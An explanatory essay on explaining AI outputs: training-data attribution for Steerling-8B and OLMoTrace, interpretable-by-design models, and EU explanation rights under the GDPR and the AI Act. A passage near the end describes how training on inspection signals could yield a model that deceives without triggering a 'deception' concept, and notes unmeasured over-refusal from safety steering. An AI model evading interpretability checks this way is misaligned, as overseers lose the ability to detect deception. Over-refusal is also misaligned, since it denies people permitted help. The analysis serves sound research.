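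They report that the index has a recall of 96.8%. To measure this, they searched for each of 1,000 chunks taken from the index and counted how often that chunk appeared among the top ten results. An exact search would have found it every time, so the test measures how much accuracy the compression and grouping lose. That loss is small, but a chatbot's answer usually has no exact match in the index, and its vector has to go through the projection before the search. This test could produce a high score even if the projection sent answers to the wrong part of the index, and it doesn't measure whether the retrieved text shaped the answer.

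Madsen and colleagues write that similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representation of the text, and that this "holds by construction" when the same encoder (the part of a system that turns text into vectors) does both the retrieval and the prediction. But in the index they describe, Qwen's encoder produced the training vectors and Steerling's does the prediction, so they would need to show by experiment that the condition holds approximately. One could run a million training chunks through Steerling-8B itself, find each answer's nearest neighbours among the resulting vectors, and check whether a search using the projection and Qwen's vectors returns the same ones.

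### "Trace" in the report and in the marketing

Madsen and colleagues include the disclaimer "Similarity not causation" and later describe the method as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Even calling it a proxy requires some evidence that similarity and influence are correlated.

Guide Labs has been less careful elsewhere. Its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model "can trace any token it generates" to its training data, and that this data "drove the output". Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining*, which applies the index to harmful outputs, correctly describes the method as tracing text "semantically to the closest training documents", but then states that the outputs "reveal their sources with striking clarity". *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), which announces a product built on the model, lists the inability to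 trace outputs to training data among the problems the product fixes. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive and a co-author of the technical report, promises "full training data traceability" in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay he revised in March 2026.

"Trace" is vague enough to cover a search for similar text, but "drove" and "sources" describe causes, which the retrieval method doesn't establish. A customer who reads only the announcements could reasonably believe that Steerling-8B identifies the documents an answer came from.

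### Supporting a statement and producing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *corroborative* sources, which support what the model wrote, from *contributive* sources, which helped to produce it.

Whether a source corroborates a statement depends only on the source and the statement. Worledge and colleagues give three possible tests: the source contains the same words, it contains a valid paraphrase, or the statement follows logically from it. The source can come from anywhere, including a web page the model never saw, and it would equally support the same statement from a different model.

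A contributive source has to come from the training data, and the test compares the model with one trained without that source. One version of the test, which influence methods estimate, is whether the loss on the output would change. The other is whether the retrained model would still give an answer with the same meaning. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the exact figure is gone. It did not contribute if the answer became 3,475,000 metres, which is the same distance.

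OLMoTrace is on the corroborative side of this division because it would find the same phrases if a person had typed the answer. But matching words are a poor guide to whether a document supports an answer. For example, a chatbot giving investment advice might say "most actively managed funds do worse than the index after fees", and a fund manager's website might contain the same words after "It is a myth that". The tool would then match the chatbot's sentence to a page that contradicts it.

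Keyword search has a similar weakness, because it normally ignores very common words. Sindlinger and colleagues had to include those words in the search for their grammar tests, since some of their sentence pairs differed only in a word such as a negation. *FASTTRACK* (2024) objects more generally that search methods rank passages by relevance and neglect whether they support the claim. This matters most when the training data contain conflicting statements, as news reports from different years often do.

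The table applies these distinctions to the sentence about actively managed funds, using four imagined training documents.

| Training document | Resembles the sentence? | Supports it? | Helped produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund manager's page calling it a myth | Yes, word for word | No | Possibly, since it contains the whole phrase |
| A table of fund returns and fees over 20 years | Hardly at all | Yes, after some arithmetic | Probably very little |
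| An advice column about buying a used car | No | No | Possibly, if the model learned its plain, cautious tone there |
| One of thousands of articles recommending index funds | Yes | Yes, if it gives evidence | Slightly |

OLMoTrace could find the fund manager's page, and the Steerling index would probably return it along with some of the articles. Both would probably miss the column about used cars, because it resembles the sentence only in manner. The table of returns is the best evidence for the man with the savings, but a search for similar prose could easily miss it.

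The last row shows why a list of contributing documents can be hard to produce even in principle. Thousands of articles influenced the sentence, so it would almost certainly keep its meaning without any one of them. No single article therefore counts as a contributor under the second of Worledge and colleagues' tests, even if the advice depends on all of them together.

### How often similar text is influential text

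The difference between similarity and influence would matter less in practice if similar passages were usually the influential ones. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two agree. They note that OLMoTrace uses only similarity, and wanted to know whether influence estimates would be worth the extra computation. They gave 100 prompts to each of six small language models. For every response, they ranked 100,000 training documents, once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC, the approximate influence method that Grosse and colleagues used.

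For OLMo2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, an average of 11 of the 100 most similar documents were also among the 100 most influential. The top-100 lists of two unrelated rankings would share a document only about one time in ten, so this overlap is far above chance. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. In one case, about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and the influence method ranked it 9,772nd.

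Both rankings could be wrong. EK-FAC is an estimate with a mixed record, and nobody retrained the models to see which list was more accurate. Anders and colleagues did find that cruder influence estimates, which leave out the Hessian, shared only 1% of their top 100 results with BM25. They conclude that better influence measures agree more with similarity, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use similarity search, since it takes less computation.

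They suggest using similarity to pick candidates and influence to re-rank them. But the influence method can only re-rank documents that the similarity search has found. Of the 100 most influential documents for OLMo2-1B, only 28% were among the 1,000 most similar, so a shortlist of 1,000 would miss the other 72%. That shortlist was 1% of the documents in this experiment. It would be a far smaller share of a training set of 3 billion documents, and could well miss more.

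Anders and colleagues didn't test vector search, the method Steerling-8B uses. The evidence is mixed on whether it does better than keyword search, even though it can recognise a paraphrase. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned a model on facts it had not already learned and then looked for the training examples it had learned each fact from. BM25 beat both vector search and TracIn, an influence method that compares gradients.

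The result changes when the shared wording is removed. *DATE-LM* (2025), the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues found keyword search to be weak, uses training data with consistently altered facts, so the relevant examples no longer overlap with the question in the usual way. Influence methods found those examples more often than BM25 or a search using the model's own vectors. Removing the examples they identified and retraining the model also changed its factual answers the most. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that its own influence method also outperformed BM25 and GECKO, a vector-search model, when judged by changes in the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers.

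Similarity search therefore seems a reasonable way to find the origin of a fact when the output repeats the wording of the training text. It is much less reliable when a model has learned something from one kind of document and expressed it in the wording of another, and users can't tell from the similarity score alone which case applies.

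## Models designed to be interpretable

One can explain an output by how the model calculated it from the input, rather than by the training examples behind it. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate tool that analyses a finished model not designed to be interpretable. An *inherently interpretable model* needs no such tool, because its developers made specified parts of its calculation readable. Steerling-8B is inherently interpretable and offers three kinds of explanation, one of which is a search for similar training text.

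### The argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong some of the time. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether her own case is in that 10%.

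Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that their finding was about their own model. COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the formula is secret.

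Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data come in columns with clear meanings. A program called CORELS produced a short list of rules for the same task. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin thinks such cases are common because, if many models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well.

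In the same year, the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that proven reliability matters more than understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. His argument doesn't strictly contradict Rudin's rule, which applies only when the readable model is equally good, but it is relevant when the readable model is worse. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned whether simple types of model are easier to understand. A linear formula with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

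The evidence that most complicates Rudin's argument comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. People may still need time and training to use a readable model well.

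### How post-hoc explanations go wrong

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the factors it names. Madsen and colleagues review the common post-hoc methods and argue that none guarantees faithfulness.

Gradient methods rank inputs by how fast the output responds to a tiny change in each. Suppose a credit model's score rises with income up to $40,000 a year and stays level above that. For an applicant who earns $60,000, the gradient for income is zero, so the method gives income no importance. But her score would be much lower if she earned $20,000, and she probably cares more about that sort of change than about one extra dollar.

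Perturbation methods, of which SHAP is the best known, replace an input with a neutral value and record how the output changes. Neutral values are hard to find because the altered input may not resemble real data. For example, no borrower in a bank's records has an income of zero and an age of zero, so the model's output for one is unreliable. Random or blank tokens in a sentence cause the same problem for most language models.

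Other tools examine the model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside the model to detect, say, whether a passage is about risk. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal states into thousands of recurring patterns, which researchers then try to name. Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026) for the finding that autoencoders with different random starting values produce different patterns, and that random autoencoders match fully trained ones on some standard tests.

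A chatbot can also write out its reasoning, but ordinary training doesn't force the written reasons to match the calculation that produced the answer. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model from one training run, and the explanation for another equally accurate model can be the opposite in the same case.

Guide Labs sells an alternative to these methods, and its staff wrote this critique. They concede that each method can succeed in principle. A bank can check a post-hoc explanation of its credit model fairly easily by changing an applicant's income and running the model again, but this is much harder to do for a paragraph of text.

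### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives a borrower points for each characteristic and adds them up. The points usually come from logistic regression, which adds up effects on the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). Suppose the starting value is −2.0, high debts add 0.9, a good income subtracts 0.4 and a short time in the job adds 0.1. The total is −1.4, which corresponds to about a 20% chance of default.

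To make a scorecard, the bank rescales and rounds these numbers. If it wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, one unit of log-odds equals about 29 points. The borrower then loses 26 points for her debts, gains 12 for her income and loses 3 for her time in the job. An employee can check the calculation by hand.

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each characteristic:

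log-odds = constant + f₁(debt) + f₂(income) + f₃(years in job) + …

The curves can bend, so risk might fall steeply over the first two years in a job and then level off. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns the curves by going through the characteristics in turn and fitting a very small decision tree for each one to the errors that remain. It repeats this thousands of times. The trees for income add up to the income curve, which an analyst can plot. The method can also add a few terms for pairs of characteristics, shown as coloured grids.

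In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues applied such a model to data on pneumonia patients. One term lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers could see the term and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

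These models lose little accuracy on tabular data, and often none. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori and colleagues reported that an explainable boosting machine scored 0.928 when predicting people's income bracket from census data, compared with 0.927 for XGBoost, a leading opaque method, and 0.907 for logistic regression. On loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and Joanna Radin (2019) found a difference in accuracy of less than one percentage point between a deep neural network and much simpler models. The largest of these comparisons, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by Kruschel and colleagues (2025), covers seven kinds of additive model, seven other common methods and 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict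 trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

Opaque methods have improved too. TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, clearly outperformed tuned versions of methods like XGBoost on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. If a bank's additive model performs as well as XGBoost, a newer opaque model may still perform better. The bank can train both and measure the difference.

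### Concept bottlenecks

An additive model needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a person's debt, unlike the fourteenth token of a prompt. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid this problem by predicting in two steps. For example, a neural network estimates from a knee X-ray whether features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, are present. A simpler model then grades the arthritis using only those estimates. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes.

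Steerling-8B applies this idea to text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), by researchers outside the company, describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model from Mistral write tags for each, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped tags with similar meanings (such as "missing pet" and "missing dog") into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The Mistral model then named the remaining clusters. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including some separate labels for tone, demographic references and safety. About 38% of the concepts are scientific.

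A smaller model then labelled all the training text, but its labels are rather imprecise. When the Mistral model rated a sample for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 2.94, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that it is only weakly present. That model had also written the original tags, so it was partly evaluating its own work, though human raters gave slightly higher scores on small samples from the earlier stages.

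### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B fills in blanked-out tokens, working through a text in blocks of 64, where most chatbots predict one token after another. For each position, 32 layers of ordinary neural network produce a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. In most language models this goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first divides it into three lists of the same length:

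- The *known* part comes from the concepts with labels. The model gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, keeps the 32 highest, multiplies each by that concept's own list of 4,096 numbers, and adds up the results.
- The *unknown* part works the same way with 101,196 further concepts, which have no labels and which the model developed during training. It keeps the 128 highest.
- The *residual* is whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the other two.

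The output layer scores a token by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight for that token and adding up the products. Because this is only multiplication and addition, one can do it separately for each part, and the results add up exactly:

token's score = known contribution + unknown contribution + residual contribution

One can also split the known contribution into a separate figure for each concept.

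The model learns concepts from labels during training. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk but doesn't give its position, so the training software combines the concept's activations across all the chunk's tokens. If a chunk has two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.7. Training pushes this towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Other penalties push the unknown part to account for what the labels miss without duplicating the known part. The software also drops the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it too much.

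Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the three parts add up to the original hidden state. In ordinary use, then, one could delete the concept module without changing any token's score. The exact sum does not by itself show that the split is informative, because any list of numbers can be written as two arbitrary lists plus a remainder. Whether the split is informative depends on how small the remainder is and whether the labels fit.

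*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter module with no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a smaller model and kept the residual because the model scored 36% with it and about 31% without it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

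### How much passes through labelled concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the role of the concepts by taking the absolute size of each contribution and calculating what share comes from the known and unknown parts combined. They call this share "concept contribution". The table shows it for three invented candidates for the next word in some investment advice.

| Word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Score | Concept contribution | Score without residual |
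|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fund | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 90% | 4.5 |
| stock | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 98% | 4.7 |
| bond | 3.0 | −2.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 92% | 0.1 |

For "fund", the measure is 90%, but only 3.0 of the 5.0, or 60%, comes from concepts with a human label. The other rows show two more ways a high figure can mislead. "Fund" scores higher than "stock" only because of the residual, even though it is a small part of either score. For "bond", the known and unknown parts nearly cancel out, so the residual makes up most of the score while the measure stays above 90%.

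The real average for Steerling-8B is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. Madsen and colleagues don't report how the 87.6% divides between known and unknown concepts, so labelled concepts could account for most of it or fairly little. This split is the most important number missing from their report. It should be easy to supply, since Guide Labs has published a notebook that separates each token's score into known, unknown and residual contributions.

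Guide Labs defines a concept as something the model computes with, together with a description for humans. The unknown, or unlabelled, concepts have no description until someone looks at the words they make more likely and names them. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) gives some appealing examples, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. On the company's measure of coherence, most of the labelled concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and the unlabelled ones around 0.20 to 0.30, although a language model rated both groups about equally clear. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also name patterns after training.

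The residual seems to matter less than it might, since Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. This is better evidence than the 87.6% figure because the tests measure the model's answers.

### Whether the labels fit

Madsen and colleagues tested their labels on people in two stages. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label. Nine people who hadn't seen the label tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%.

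Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and wrong labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The machine-written labels are therefore at least as good as the names people came up with from the same words. But this second stage covered only 0.1% of the list, and Madsen and colleagues say the study doesn't certify every concept.

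Guide Labs also tested the labels against the training text, but a user needs to know whether they fit what the model computes. To check this, the researchers looked up the words that each concept makes more likely and asked the Mistral model whether they matched the label. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, a little below "mostly represent the concept". Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

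In an example from the report, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to one chunk of the answer are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064). If these figures are shares of the total, the five together account for about 5%. The concepts are topics and features of style, and advice to put everything into one stock would presumably involve risk and investing too, so the list doesn't explain why the model recommended diversifying instead.

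### What interpretability costs

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had the module. They tested ordinary next-token models and models that fill in blanks, like Steerling-8B, at four levels of computation and with at most 5 billion parameters. The models with the module did slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow with more computation. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

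The measures of interpretability also improved with scale, though the trends were noisy. Concept contribution and the fit between concepts and their words were both slightly lower in Steerling-8B than expected from the small models. The small models are also an imperfect guide because the list of concepts has the same length at every size, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest small-model runs with the module, and there was no equivalent opaque model to compare it with.

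Madsen and colleagues instead compare it with other companies' models. They state that it comes within about 10% of those models' average, even though the others used 2 to 16 times more computation.

| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
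| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B 6.2 points (11%) behind, close to the stated gap. But the gap varies widely by model. Steerling-8B beats two models from 2023 and trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. LLaDA, which also works by filling in blanks, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the computation.

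Some of the model's weak performance has nothing to do with interpretability. The developers blanked out too much of the text late in the main training run, which damaged the model's general knowledge. They also included too little mathematics and code. A shorter second run raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4.

### What the guarantee covers

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions:

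1. *Nativeness*: the things an explanation names are part of the calculation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output score changes when someone alters one of them.
3. *Validity*: training has prepared the model for such alterations.
4. *Interpretation*: the human description of each thing is accurate.
5. *Coverage*: together they account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

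The paper describes the result as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. That limit is sensible, but it makes the guarantee much narrower than most buyers would expect from the phrase "inherently interpretable".

Steerling-8B meets some of the conditions better than others. Agreement is exact if a concept's activation changes just before the output layer and everything else, including the residual, stays the same. The evidence for interpretation consists of the small study and the Mistral model's ratings. Coverage depends on whether the unknown concepts are counted.

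Steerling-8B's explanations are most valid when they attribute an output to parts of the prompt. The model was trained to fill in blanks, so a blank token is a suitable way to represent missing information. These explanations use integrated gradients, a method that moves from the blank token to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. However, training covered only the two ends of that path, not the mixtures in between.

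After the main training run, the developers found a failure of validity in the concepts when they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's list of numbers to its hidden states. About a third of concepts never activated at any steering strength, because training had not included steering. The developers added some steering to the second run, after which it scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of whether the concept appeared and whether the text was well written. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 with the earlier version.

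### Objections

The researchers discuss *concept leakage*, in which an activation carries information that its label doesn't mention. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. The calculation is still exact, but the explanation is misleading because a user who sees "sports" has no reason to suspect that gender affected the output. To discourage leakage, the training software often replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, which can't carry hidden information. In a small test, ending this practice early lowered the fit between concepts and words from about 3.7 to 2.6. The practice does seem to help, but none of the four published measures tests for leakage directly. One could do so by trying to predict gender from the activation of "sports".

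A more basic objection is that the concept module comes last, after 32 opaque layers have done nearly all the computation. An explanation can show that "Risk and Danger" was active without showing how the model decided that the plan was risky. Ismail and colleagues suggest tracing each concept's activation back to words in the prompt, which would show that "all my savings" mattered but not how the model used the phrase.

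This matters for a demonstration in Plant and Guo's announcement of the company's chatbot, Clarity. They ask it to describe a computer scientist and get a very male description. When they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral, and they conclude that one can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. But suppressing a group of nouns changes the chatbot's wording, while the layers before the module may still associate computer science with men. The chatbot might still rank male applicants higher in gender-neutral language.

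Guide Labs' training rewarded Steerling-8B for activating the right concepts, and a post on the forum LessWrong argues that the model could therefore look interpretable without those concepts having any real effect. Safety researchers often warn against training a model on the signals they use to inspect it, since the model may learn to produce reassuring signals while behaving as before.

The exact sum partly addresses this, because if one activation changes and the rest stay the same, the score changes by a known amount. The training signal is also fairly harmless, because it rewards recognising the topic of a passage and does not reward hiding anything. That could change, as Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training might reward a model based on which concepts it uses to decide. A developer who penalised a "deception" concept in this way could end up with the kind of model the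 warning describes, one that deceives without activating that concept.

There is little independent evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, by changing their internal states and comparing the answers before and after. It concludes in its title that "mechanistic methods cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". That conclusion covers several methods and both models. The paper also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only about 8% are.

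Guide Labs' own results are more favourable. Its paper *Alignment Without Retraining* reports that controlling concepts reduced the share of harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts from 80% to 29%. The method suppressed harmful concepts and also copied the activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that", so some of the improvement may come from making the model refuse. The figures don't measure how often the model would also refuse harmless questions. The company acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

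The last objection is that Steerling-8B is far less capable than the strongest models. It solves 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while the strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rudin's rule requires an interpretable model only where it performs as well, so it would seldom require one for demanding language tasks today. Madsen and colleagues reply that the penalty stays small as models grow, and that the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. They may be right, but nobody has trained a frontier model with the module. They also expect weaker guarantees when a developer adds the module to a finished model, so a developer that wanted the full benefit would have to train a new model from scratch.

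## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Companies and regulators disagreed for years about how much information that meant, and the leading answer comes from a dispute over a phone contract in Austria.

### The refused phone contract

A mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic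 data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

That ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation, because the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

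- the data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court reason to want a check. It asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much a company has to reveal, whether the customer must be able to verify it, and what happens when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

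### What the Court required

In paragraph 58 of its judgment, the Court describes the right as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" when a company uses someone's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation is meant to help people use their other GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and give their side, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. It must therefore be concise and easy to understand.

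Under paragraph 59, a company can't comply by just sending the customer a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Paragraph 60, drawing on guidelines by European regulators, recommends simple ways of explaining the rationale or criteria for the decision. Under paragraph 61, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, even if the system is complex. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that she must understand *how* the company used them.

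In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how a person's data would have had to differ to change the decision. The Court offers it as one thing a national court might accept, so a company can't assume that every counterfactual will be enough.

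The word "actually" also means that the explanation has to be faithful, the technical term for accurately describing how the result was calculated. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting didn't fit the refusal, and the Court held that the company must explain how it obtained the result that led to the refusal. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the calculation would presumably fail for the same reason.

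Explaining a decision is easy enough with a scorecard but harder with an opaque model. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out that local or counterfactual explanations of an opaque model can take a lot of work and still be approximate, and that it is unclear what explanation a company using such a model would have to provide. Evans and colleagues think a company can comply without a fully interpretable model, but not if it can't explain how it reached a decision or if it simply trusts the vendor's claims of high performance.

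### Secrets and other people's data

If a company believes that a full explanation would expose trade secrets or personal data about third parties, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law can't settle in advance what a judge has to weigh case by case.

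The expert's list of other customers' scores falls under this procedure, and so would a list of the past borrowers who most influenced a credit model. A bank could not simply send either list to an applicant. The borrowers' records contain incomes and defaults, and even with the names removed, an unusual job or address may identify someone.

Nobody knows yet how well the procedure will work. Data Protection Report raises the questions of which authority would have jurisdiction over a global business, how a company could appeal a disclosure order, and whether judges and regulators have the technical expertise to assess a secret algorithm.

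### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using the system) bases a decision about a person on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

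Article 86 differs from the GDPR most in how it treats human involvement. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, since regulators expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the result. Evans and colleagues add that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a third party draws strongly on it, as the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. But if a loan officer considers the score alongside the applicant's bank statements and reaches her own decision, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply, while Article 86 does.

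Article 86 is also narrower in that it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that the list includes credit scoring of individuals. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so an applicant refused by a computer alone would use the GDPR. But Evans and colleagues note that the affected "person" can be an organisation, while the GDPR protects only individuals.

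### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed parts of the Act in July 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the general starting date unchanged. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise treats 2 August as the day on which everything not postponed took effect. The delay until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

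A refused applicant would still have trouble relying on this right today. It applies only if the bank used "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the article that classifies those systems as high-risk has been postponed. Her lawyer could argue that she only has to point to the list, which already exists.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended text. For high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to operators, including deployers such as banks, only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank that uses a credit model today can therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and will owe none later unless it makes such a change. For systems intended for public authorities,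 the exemption ends in August 2030.

The bank's reading seems to fit the article's wording better, because the article exempts operators from "this Regulation", not just from the design rules. A narrower reading is still possible, because the amending regulation's recital on this exemption discusses new units of an existing product, additional requirements and certification. A bank doesn't need to redesign or recertify anything to explain a refusal.

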